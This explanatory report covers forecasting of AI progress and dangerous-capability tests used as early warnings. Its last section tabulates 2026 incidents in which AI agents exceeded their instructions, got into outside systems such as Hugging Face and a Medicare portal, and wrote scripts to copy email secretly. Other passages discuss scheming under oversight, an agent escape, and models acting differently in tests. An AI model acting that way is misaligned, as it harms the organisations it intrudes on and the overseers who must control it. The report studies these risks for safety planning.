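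| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Yet the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, so the superforecasters' record of forecasting world politics gave them no advantage on AI.

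The forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies, so they were not underestimating technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat extending the trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slowly changing quantities, which suits such rules.

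### A year of forecasts for 2025

Forecasts for 2025 were much closer on benchmarks. Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to predict how AI would progress over the following year, and 421 people answered. Most had no more than a few years' experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table uses results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The last column divides the actual gain by the predicted gain, so a figure above 1 means progress was faster than the median forecaster expected.

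| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Actual ÷ predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench (computer-security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
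| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |

By the same measure, the first MATH forecast had a ratio of 7.5. The improvement is real, but the later forecasters had some help because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Anyone who answered after the announcement had already seen more than half of the gain they were forecasting.

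The revenue forecast started from a figure that was probably too low. The number for OpenAI dated from August 2024, and the three companies together were probably earning about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Epoch AI points out that forecasters who expected revenue to double or triple would still have guessed far too low with the correct figure, because revenue grew almost fivefold.

### The expert panel

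Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly surveyed AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, so they probably gave their answers some thought.

In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert substantially underestimated progress.

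The site changes its problems regularly, and this score came from an earlier set, from the third quarter of 2025. According to a comment under the institute's article, that set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that the forecast was too low, but weaker evidence that models had reached the level expected for 2030. Earlier models had together solved three of the problems, but none had solved more than one.

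When a later survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest METR time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

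The experts' median forecast is almost what METR's old trend would have given, though they may not have reasoned from that trend. Doubling every 212 days, as in the old trend, would take 1.5 hours in April to about 3.5 hours by the end of December. Doubling every 89 days, the faster rate METR had been measuring since 2024, would take it to almost 11 hours.

The forecast remains open until the end of 2026. Companies have released much stronger models since May, so the best horizon has probably passed both medians, though METR's difficulty in measuring long tasks could leave the exact value uncertain. The panel's median expert also predicted that a model would reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster predicted 2028. Starting from 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026, even the slower trend would reach eight hours in February 2027.

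### Forecasts of dangerous capabilities

Forecasts of when models will become able to cause severe harm matter more for warning than benchmarks of general ability. The 2025 survey included some of these forecasts. OpenAI's safety policy at the time graded its models low, medium, high or critical in each of four risk areas, and forecasters gave the probability that each grade would rise by one level during the year.

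| Area | Possible change | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

The three scored forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, which is no better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to show that the forecasters lacked skill, but the one they got wrong had the most serious consequences.

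A model could reach the high grade in that area by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat, or by giving someone with basic training enough help to create a known one. Epoch AI found that many forecasters doubted models would help experts in this way, probably correctly, but underestimated how much models would help non-experts. Forecasters also had to predict OpenAI's decisions, because the company assigned the grades and could remove a category, as it did with persuasion.

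Specialists made a similar mistake about AI's abilities in biology. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported on a study of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters. Most of the experts had expected AI to reach one critical threshold no earlier than 2030, but models had crossed it in early 2025. The participants also thought recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely.

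A five-year error about a milestone that AI has already reached comes partly from not knowing what current models can do. A warning system that relied on these experts would have raised the alarm after the event, however well they understood biology. Such errors should be among the easiest to prevent, because someone can test the best current models and show the experts the results before asking for forecasts.

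### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes in detail how AI might progress from 2025 to 2027 as it takes over AI research. Early in 2026, the project graded the first part in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and estimated that the quantities it had predicted were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

At a constant 65% of the scenario's pace, an event that the scenario placed in April 2027, two years after publication, would come in May 2028, about 37 months after publication. But a constant pace is a poor assumption, because progress in the scenario accelerates as AI automates more research.

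The same result can look like a near miss when judged by the score reached, or a substantial delay when judged by the pace of progress. The AI 2027 scenario expected coding agents to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best actual score was 82% at the end of September, which *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) called remarkably close. But o3 had already scored 71.7% in December 2024. If the forecast's deadline is taken to be the end of August, the score rose from that starting point at only about 70% of the predicted pace.

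The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, and the overall score depends on which components it chose to count. "Uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up research, scored 17%. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one author explained that this score was low mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the outset. A METR study published after the scenario had found that AI slowed some developers down. The project said it wished it had better estimates of uplift. Revenue was ahead of the scenario's forecast.

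The grading supports the view that 2025 was slower than the scenario in most respects, but 65% is a rough average. The forecasters had little reason to understate their own success, so the direction of the error is more believable than its size. Despite the slower year, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that their expected dates for advanced AI had become slightly earlier.

### When forecast dates move

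Forecast dates can also move later while AI improves. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts of general AI had fallen from about 50 years away to about five as of 2025, which implied a date of roughly 2030, even for questions that required robotic abilities. By late July 2026, however, the median date for Metaculus's "first general AI system" was October 2032. METR's time horizons grew several-fold over roughly the same period.

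Part of such a shift can happen without anyone becoming more sceptical. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has the same chance of happening each year, with a median of five years from now. If a year passes without it, her median is still five years away, so the forecast date has moved one year later. That could account for about half of the change on Metaculus, though this is a rough calculation based on a round figure of five years.

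The rest of the shift in the median date could reflect doubts about abilities that benchmarks do not measure, such as robotics, or a correction of dates that had been too early. The group of forecasters may also have changed. A shift in the median is therefore weak evidence about how fast AI is progressing, and an analyst would need the forecasters' reasons to interpret it.

Researchers' forecasts in surveys have shifted even more abruptly. Sarma and colleagues cite two surveys, about a year apart, in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. Changing only the wording of a question can shift answers by 10 to 15 years. At least one forecast in each pair must have been wrong by many years, so neither date deserves much weight.

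The Forecasting Research Institute also had to correct the wording of its account of a question about future scenarios, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. Participants had been predicting how the panel would later judge the state of AI, rather than giving their own probability that a scenario would happen.

### Distance and direction

In tournaments on world politics, forecasts were less accurate the further ahead they were made. Resolved AI forecasts don't yet show such a clear pattern. The first MATH forecast, made ten months ahead, missed by 38 percentage points, while the survey forecast for FrontierMath, made about a year ahead, missed by less than one point. The main difference was that Minerva, an unexpected advance, came after the MATH forecast, while o3 came early enough for many survey respondents to take it into account.

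Longer-range forecasts leave more time for such advances, so accuracy should depend on how far ahead a forecast looks. Too few forecasts have resolved so far to measure the size of the effect.

Forecasting a score is also easier than forecasting when AI will reach it. Forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro rise by less than five percentage points a year between 2026 and 2030. At that rate, a 19-point error in the score means a four-year error in the date. Forecasters who expect slow progress will therefore be far off on dates even when they are only moderately off on scores.

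Most of the errors have been underestimates. General forecasters and many experts have underestimated AI on mathematics, programming, computer security and biology. The four AI results in the 2022 tournament were closely related, because the same improvements to language models helped with every test. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four occurring.

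Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based partly on conversations with Forecasting Research Institute staff, describes two explanations for forecasters' errors. Forecasters may have made one large mistake about AI between 2022 and 2026 that affected their answers to every related question and may not recur. Or their usual method of starting from how often similar things happened in the past may work badly in AI, where people who reasoned from scaling laws did better. The record is too short to choose between these explanations, but several years of errors in the same direction are a good reason to widen the upper end of a forecast.

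Some forecasts have overestimated AI progress. *2025 in AI predictions* lists confident claims that failed. Elon Musk thought AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and someone else gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize mathematics problems that year. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of these problems by the end of the year, which Astral Codex Ten counts as another underestimate. Enthusiasts tended to expect events too soon, while general forecasters tended to expect them too late, so the right correction depends on who made the forecast.

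AI systems have become good forecasters, but they do not yet solve the problem of forecasting AI milestones. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger recount that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to match top human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it in one or two. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the Forecasting Research Institute found probable parity in July 2026, which favours Cowen's forecast.

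In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a general forecasting contest, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In a separate Metaculus comparison that summer, professional forecasters scored slightly higher than the best AI systems, but the gap was far too small to be statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). However, the AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress, as people have.

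### Whether short-range skill helps with long-range questions

The 2022 tournament gave no support for using short-range scores to choose long-range advisers, which would make sense if people who forecast the next year well also had better judgment about the next few decades. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-range accuracy with their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100 and found correlations close to zero.

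Similarly, in the survey about 2025, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. One reason is that people can agree about next year's scores but disagree about what they mean. Someone may expect rapid progress on programming tests and still think those tests are weak evidence of how well AI could do most jobs.

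These findings don't rule out that short-range skill helps with long-range questions. We can't tell from a correlation between skill and beliefs whose beliefs are right, and the long-range questions are still open. The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament will resolve in 2030. Until then, a good short-range record is a reason to trust someone's short-range forecasts, but little reason to trust their long-range ones.

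Large surprises also seem to change long-range views only slightly. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters to rate how much AI would affect society by 2040 on Silver's ten-level scale. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that general AI exists, with a median date of 2050 if that happens.

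### Conditional trees

If benchmark surprises don't change people's long-range views much, it is worth asking what would. The Forecasting Research Institute has used a method called conditional trees to find out:

1. Experts agree on a later outcome, such as a catastrophe caused by AI before a given date.
2. They propose nearer events that might make it more or less likely.
3. For each event, an expert gives the probability that it will happen, the probability of the outcome if it does, and the probability of the outcome if it doesn't.
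4. Researchers calculate how far her view is likely to move once she learns whether the event has happened, and rank the events accordingly.
5. They can then repeat the questions under each branch, asking which further events would matter if the first one happened and which if it didn't.

In a hypothetical example, an expert puts the chance of a catastrophic deployment by 2035 at 10% and considers three events that could happen by the end of 2027.

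| Event | Chance of event | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if not | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents complete month-long projects | 50% | 14% | 6% | 4.0 points |
| An AI agent escapes and survives for a month | 5% | 48% | 8% | 3.8 points |
| Investment in data centres sets a record | 90% | 10.2% | 8.2% | 0.4 points |

The expected change is the average of the two possible moves, weighted by probability. For the escape, it is 5% of 38 points plus 95% of 2 points, or 3.8 points. An escape would alarm the expert far more than a month-long project, but it ranks slightly lower because she thinks it so unlikely. Record investment ranks last because she already expects it.

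The ranking depends on how researchers measure the change. Squaring each change before averaging gives the expected improvement in the expert's Brier score, and by that measure the escape ranks first, with 0.0076 against 0.0016 for the projects. Squaring gives more weight to rare events that would change her mind completely. An agency that could afford to monitor only one sign would have to choose the measure that suited its purpose.

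The expert's answers also imply a likelihood ratio for each event. An escape would raise the odds of catastrophe from 1:9 to 12:13, a ratio of about 8. For the month-long projects, the ratio is about 1.5. These ratios resemble the diagnostic values that economists calculate for banking crises, but they come entirely from the expert's beliefs. If she is wrong about what leads to catastrophe, a high-ranking event may have no predictive value. Testing whether an event predicts catastrophe requires a record of outcomes, because conditional trees only measure how much the event would change a forecaster's mind.

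METR and the institute took a related approach in METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025). They gave 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters several hypothetical results on tests of AI research ability, and asked them to predict how much AI progress would accelerate, and how society would change, if those results came true. One aim was to find where the experts disagreed most about what a test result would mean.

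Forecasters can later check whether a near-term event happened and whether their views changed as much as they had said they would, but they can never score a forecast for the branch that didn't happen. According to Astral Codex Ten, institute researchers are studying this problem with the strategy game Freeciv, in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. They hope to learn how well AI systems predict the consequences of a choice. When the institute tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions.

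## Dangerous-capability tests as short-range alarms

Once an early version of a model exists, its developer can check for dangerous capabilities more directly than forecasters can, by giving it tasks that resemble dangerous uses. To use such a test as a warning, someone has to decide in advance which result counts as an alarm. The model should reach that result before it can cause severe harm, because safeguards take time to build.

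### From a threat to a test

Testers can't let a model help with a real attack, so they divide the threat into steps and test the abilities those steps require. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) calls these abilities precursory capabilities and defines them as "but for" skills, meaning simpler skills without which the dangerous action is impossible. In its example, a burglar who wants to empty a vault has to be able to hold tools before he can use them precisely, and use them precisely before he can pick a lock.

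Pistillo and Stix order the skills by how close they are to a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. They illustrate this with scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden goal. Furthest from the red line, a system can reason about itself and about how others can affect it. Closer to the line, it can work out that it would do better to hide its goals, then pursue them covertly, and finally do so under strong oversight. The order shows which skills have to come first, but not when they will appear. Like the Israeli checklist of 1973, it also fails if a system can reach the same result by another route.

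Not every danger deserves an alarm of this kind. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, uses "tripwire" for an ability that would oblige a developer to have strong safeguards in place, and to delay the model if they weren't ready. He proposes five criteria:

- There is a plausible account of how a model with the ability, widely deployed without special safeguards, would endanger society.
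- Reducing the risk to a low level could require safeguards that are difficult to build.
- Without those safeguards, there is a substantial chance of more than $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but real chance of more than $100 billion.
- The description is specific enough to guide the design of a very hard test.
- The ability might emerge fairly soon.

Fraud may fail the third criterion, because early incidents could lead banks to improve their defences before losses became catastrophic. Karnofsky's six candidates include guiding a non-expert through making a biological or chemical weapon, greatly speeding up the discovery of valuable software flaws, and automating AI research. He offers them as a starting point for debate.

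Karnofsky also explains why easy tests become less useful as models improve. Suppose a dangerous model would pass an easy test 99% of the time and a harmless one 40% of the time. If the probability of danger was 10% before the test, failing lowers it to about 0.2% and passing raises it to about 22%. If harmless models pass 95% of the time a few years later, passing leaves the probability at about 10%. Nearly every model then passes, so the test rarely changes the estimate much.

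Karnofsky's remedy is to describe a "limit eval" for each tripwire, the hardest relevant test that someone could in principle run within a year or so. For biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model passed, it might still be unable to cause the harm in practice, but no harder test would be available to show this. He thinks developers should then assume there is a strong possibility that the model is dangerous.

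### How far below the danger to set the alarm

In the worst case, a model passes the alarm level the day after a test. Nobody notices until the next test, and only then does work on the safeguards begin. The distance between the alarm and the dangerous level should therefore be at least

margin = rate of progress × (testing interval + time to prepare safeguards)

If an ability grows by doubling, the margin is easiest to measure in doublings. The number of doublings is the total time in brackets divided by the doubling time.

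The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, first estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and later revised this to 4.7 months. The table applies both estimates to an invented danger level, at which a model can complete cyber tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours.

| Testing interval | Preparation time | Alarm level at 8-month doubling | Alarm level at 4.7-month doubling |
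|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 14 hours | 7 hours |
| 1 month | 6 months | 22 hours | 14 hours |
| 6 months | 24 months | 3 hours | 29 minutes |

In the first row, 12 months is one and a half doublings at the slower pace, so the alarm should be set at 40 hours divided by 2.8, or 14 hours. At the faster pace, 12 months is about two and a half doublings, so the alarm should be set at half that, or 7 hours. Monthly testing would let the developer keep the alarm at 14 hours even at the faster pace.

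A developer who believed the slower estimate could lose most of the warning. If she set the alarm at 14 hours and the real doubling time was 4.7 months, models would reach the danger level seven months after they reached the alarm level. If she tested them six months after they reached the alarm level, she would have one month left to do six months of work. By May 2026, AISI had found that new models exceeded both trends, so even the last column could be too optimistic.

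The formula also assumes steady progress, which a capability jump interrupts. If one release tripled the length of tasks that models could complete, that length could rise from just below 14 hours to above 40 with no model in between.

The bottom row uses a preparation time close to the one Clymer and colleagues gave for most safety practices, which was more than two years. An alarm set at 29 minutes would go off for many models that are nowhere near dangerous. Developers can't wait for a test result when safeguards need this much preparation, so they have to start building them based on longer-range signs.

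### What happens when tests miss abilities

So far the tests have been perfect. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of tests that can overlook an ability. They make four main assumptions:

- Evaluators can place all dangers on a single scale of severity.
- At each point on the scale, the tests have a known rate of detecting an ability the model really has.
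- Evaluators report the highest level that any test detected.
- Tests above the model's true level always come out negative, so there are no false alarms.

Let y be the true level of danger and r(u) the detection rate at level u. The probability that the tests have detected nothing above some lower level x is

F(x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y

The integral adds up all the testing between the two levels. If the detection rate is a constant k, the true level is on average about 1/k above the detected one. This gap is about half a unit for tests with a rate of 2 and about two units for tests with a rate of 0.5.

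Bova and colleagues then set a danger threshold at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 and calculated how often tests would miss a model crossing it. They compared strong tests (a rate of 2) with tests a quarter as sensitive (a rate of 0.5). The lag is how far past the threshold a model has gone when the tests detect the crossing.

| Where the tests are sensitive | Strong tests: crossings missed | Average lag | Weak tests: crossings missed | Average lag |
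|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the whole scale | Almost none | 0.5 | Just under 10% | 1.5 |
| Up to level 6, with a rate of only 0.1 above that | About 10% | Just under 0.5 | 40% | 1.27 |

The weak tests have a shorter average lag in the second row, even though they perform worse there, because the average leaves out the crossings they never detected. Many of those would have had long lags. Judging a testing programme by how quickly it found the dangers it detected can likewise make a worse programme look better. If the threshold lies above level 6, where hardly any tests exist, both programmes miss more than 80% of crossings.

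A developer should add this gap to the margin. Suppose danger rises by one unit a quarter, tests take place every two quarters, and safeguards take another two to put in place. The simple formula gives a margin of four units. To be 90% sure of also covering the gap, the developer needs roughly 1.2 more units with the strong tests. With the weak tests it needs roughly 4.6 more, which more than doubles the margin.

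Two ways of spending a limited testing budget worked badly in the simulations. If evaluators test only for dangers near the level they think models have reached, their estimates fall further behind models' actual capabilities, because each new set of tests builds on an estimate that was already too low. If they test only for the threshold, they can't see models approaching it and may conclude that the models are safe. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting the budget between the two kinds of test. They also warn that when a release deadline is close, people may dismiss the first alarms as false positives and focus on justifying the dismissal.

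The results are theoretical. Bova and colleagues explained why it would be hard to work out detection rates from published tests by METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation. The model also has no false alarms, so it can't be used to identify tests that are too sensitive.

The most doubtful simplification is that each further test gives evaluators a fresh chance to notice the danger, because one weakness can affect every test at once. The usual example is weak elicitation, where testers don't do enough to get the model's best performance. In *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for company policies, METR asks developers to try as hard as a malicious person with full access to the model would. That can include giving the model better tools, having several copies work together and training it further on harmful tasks. If better tools would double the length of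 cyber task a model can complete, a test without them measures only half that length, and the warning comes 4.7 months late at AISI's faster estimate of the doubling time. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

### The cyber alarms of 2026

OpenAI's safety policy has two alarm levels, High and Critical. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could create unprecedented routes. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

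In April 2025 a forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complained that the High level for cyber was vague and remarked that Critical sounded extremely high. HackerNoob.tips' *OpenAI signals imminent cybersecurity high threshold as GPT-5.2-Codex transforms defensive security* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 23 January 2026 that the company would soon reach High. The first launch it treated as High followed on 5 February. Less than a year and a half after the forum post, OpenAI announced that a model had reached Critical.

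OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, disclosed that after a few days of tests the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that it was. The company released the model two days later, along with its *Safety overview* (2026).

| Signal | Later event | Lead time |
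|---|---|---|
| Altman expects High soon, 23 January | First launch treated as High, 5 February | 13 days |
| First launch treated as High, 5 February | Astra classified as Critical, 1 September | Almost 7 months |
| AISI finds models above both its trends, by May | Astra classified as Critical, 1 September | At least 3 months |
| OpenAI can't rule out Critical, 7 August | Astra released, 3 September | 27 days |
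| Astra classified as Critical, 1 September | Astra released, 3 September | 2 days |

These lead times depend on the event being warned about. The August alarm came almost four weeks before the public could use Astra. But it resulted from testing a model that already existed, so it gave no warning of the capability itself. It also apparently came after OpenAI had started using Astra internally, since the company responded by pausing internal work that didn't meet its new security requirements.

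The February classification was OpenAI's only alarm to come months before Critical. It did not forecast when a model would reach that next level, so a reader could not have used it to predict that this would happen in September. The seven-month gap is also an imprecise measure of how fast the ability grew, because OpenAI had treated the February model as High only as a precaution, and the model's real ability may have been somewhat below that level.

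It is unclear whether seven months was enough. OpenAI had strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February, and it judged them sufficient for Astra's release. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests that used tricks to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Additional filters and monitoring were meant to catch the rest. The safeguards for development were less ready. On 18 August, eleven days after the alarm, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that a significant number of Astra training and testing jobs were still on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems.

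Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can't show how much further the ability extends, so a threshold defined only by that score could not register further gains. OpenAI was also concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had been disclosed more recently, and Astra found and used two flaws that were not publicly known. In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI based its classification on all of this evidence.

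AISI used a longer test, a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, and counted the steps models completed. Models went from completing an average of 16 steps to completing the whole attack.

An average of 16 steps out of 32 can mean that a model already completes some full attacks or that it is a long way from completing one, so the average alone gives no usable lead time. Suppose a model has the same chance of success at every step and stops at its first failure. To average 16 steps, it must get each step right about 95% of the time, and it will then complete all 32 in about one attempt in five. Raising its success at each step to 98% would let it complete about half of its attempts. If instead every attempt stops at the seventeenth step because that step is very hard, the average will stay at 16 until a model can do it, and might then jump straight to 32. Testers would learn more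 from the best attempt and from a record of where the others stopped.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, but it had not concluded that Astra probably was. Such a precautionary classification can be sensible under the cost-loss rule even if most such alarms turn out to be false.

This makes precautionary alarms hard to score. "Cannot rule out" could mean a probability of 5% or 60%, and these call for very different responses. If further tests had cleared Astra, an observer couldn't fairly have called the August announcement a mistake, but couldn't have called it accurate either. A developer could solve this problem by publishing a probability with each classification. OpenAI also decided whether its own alarm had been right, although it used outside benchmarks and experts. An independent tester could make that final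 judgement instead.

### The gap between tests and harm

In biology, researchers have tried something close to Karnofsky's hardest kind of test. In a randomised trial published in 2026, novices attempted biology laboratory work with or without help from AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The trial used models from mid-2025. OpenAI said in June 2025 that its models were approaching the High level for biology and that it was already adding safeguards. AI gave the novices in the trial no measurable advantage, which could suggest that the alarm was false. Good answers to written questions may not help people much if they can't handle the equipment or tell when an experiment is going wrong.

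But so few people succeeded that the trial is weak evidence of safety. The percentages are consistent with, for example, four successes among 77 people with AI and five among 76 without it. For those counts, a 95% interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by more than three quarters to AI nearly tripling it. A tripling could matter a great deal if many people tried. The trial also can't show how much 2026 models would help novices, or how much any model would help people who already have laboratory skills.

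The result does make it less likely that the mid-2025 models had a large effect on novices. It also shows that a high score on an easier test can come well before any practical advantage. That gap is useful to a developer who wants time to prepare, as long as she doesn't treat the alarm as evidence that harm is imminent. Without more trials of this kind, nobody can estimate how long the gap usually lasts or tell whether it is shorter for cyberattacks, which a model can carry out without anyone working in a laboratory.

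### How companies set intervals and margins

METR's template, which is for developers whose models are still behind the leading ones, has the most explicit testing schedule. Once a model passes low-effort preliminary tests, the developer runs a full evaluation, then repeats it whenever a model has at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated, and at least every six months. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as well as computing power. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI reported for the largest training runs, computing power alone would take about ten months to quadruple, so the six-month limit would come first unless training methods were also improving quickly. The six-month limit also covers improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools, which a rule based on compute alone could miss.

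METR's template builds in the margin in two ways. The developer publishes early-warning thresholds, which are scores low enough that it is confident a model below them has not reached the dangerous level. Before each larger round of training, it must also argue in writing that the new model won't cross a danger threshold without the necessary safeguards, and a third party must approve the argument. If the developer can't confirm within four weeks of starting an evaluation that its security matches the model's abilities, it must stop further development until it can. The template leaves the scores blank, so a developer could adopt all these rules and still choose too small a margin.

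OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a model rated High, and also during development if the model is rated Critical. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages: research, use by employees, and use by customers. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. The first review puts a check before internal use, where the August alarm came late. Reviews between stages protect less against a model that becomes dangerous during training, so OpenAI also trains its leading models without live internet access and monitors what they do.

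The monitoring also serves as an alarm, with a range of minutes. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, the system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't rule out a false positive within another 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the company was rewriting the whole framework.

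Anthropic has moved further from fixed alarms. The first version of its policy, in 2023, defined capability levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model under existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Outsiders can't check this safety margin unless the company states how far is sufficient.

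In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and dropped the pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.4 (2026), in effect since 8 July, relies on a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, with rules for outside review. According to Anthropic, an April revision let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request these reviews and approve the reviewers. In a report, Anthropic can weigh evidence that no single threshold would capture, but the report is harder to score as a warning because there may be no fixed result that should have triggered an alarm.

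Whatever schedule a company follows, outsiders get no warning until the company tells them. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and published its safety results on 8 August, 87 days later, but it published o1-preview's results on the day of release. Pistillo and Stix therefore recommend that companies report precursory capabilities to government AI institutes as soon as they find them. With Astra, OpenAI gave the public 27 days' notice that the model might be Critical. An institute that had heard about the precursors could have begun preparing earlier, even if it couldn't tell when the first Critical model would arrive.

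## What preceded the deployments and incidents of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI could choose when to announce that Astra might be dangerous because its own staff had run the tests. A company can't announce an event it hasn't detected. During 2026, AI agents from several companies exceeded their instructions, and some got into other organisations' computers. Enough dates have since become public to show who could have foreseen these events, and when.

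### When outsiders found out

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models get into three outside organisations during tests | From April | Unclear | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the first |
| Test incident involving Google's Gemini | May | Unclear | Confirmed in September | 3 to 5 months |
| OpenAI agent gets into Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | August | Government told on 10 September | 84 days |
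| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI named its models on 21 July | 5 days, then 10 |
| Agents probe the website of Epoch AI | 20 October | Unclear | 16 November | 27 days |
| OpenAI agent writes scripts to copy email secretly, but doesn't run them | A few weeks before 18 November | Unclear | 18 November | A few weeks |

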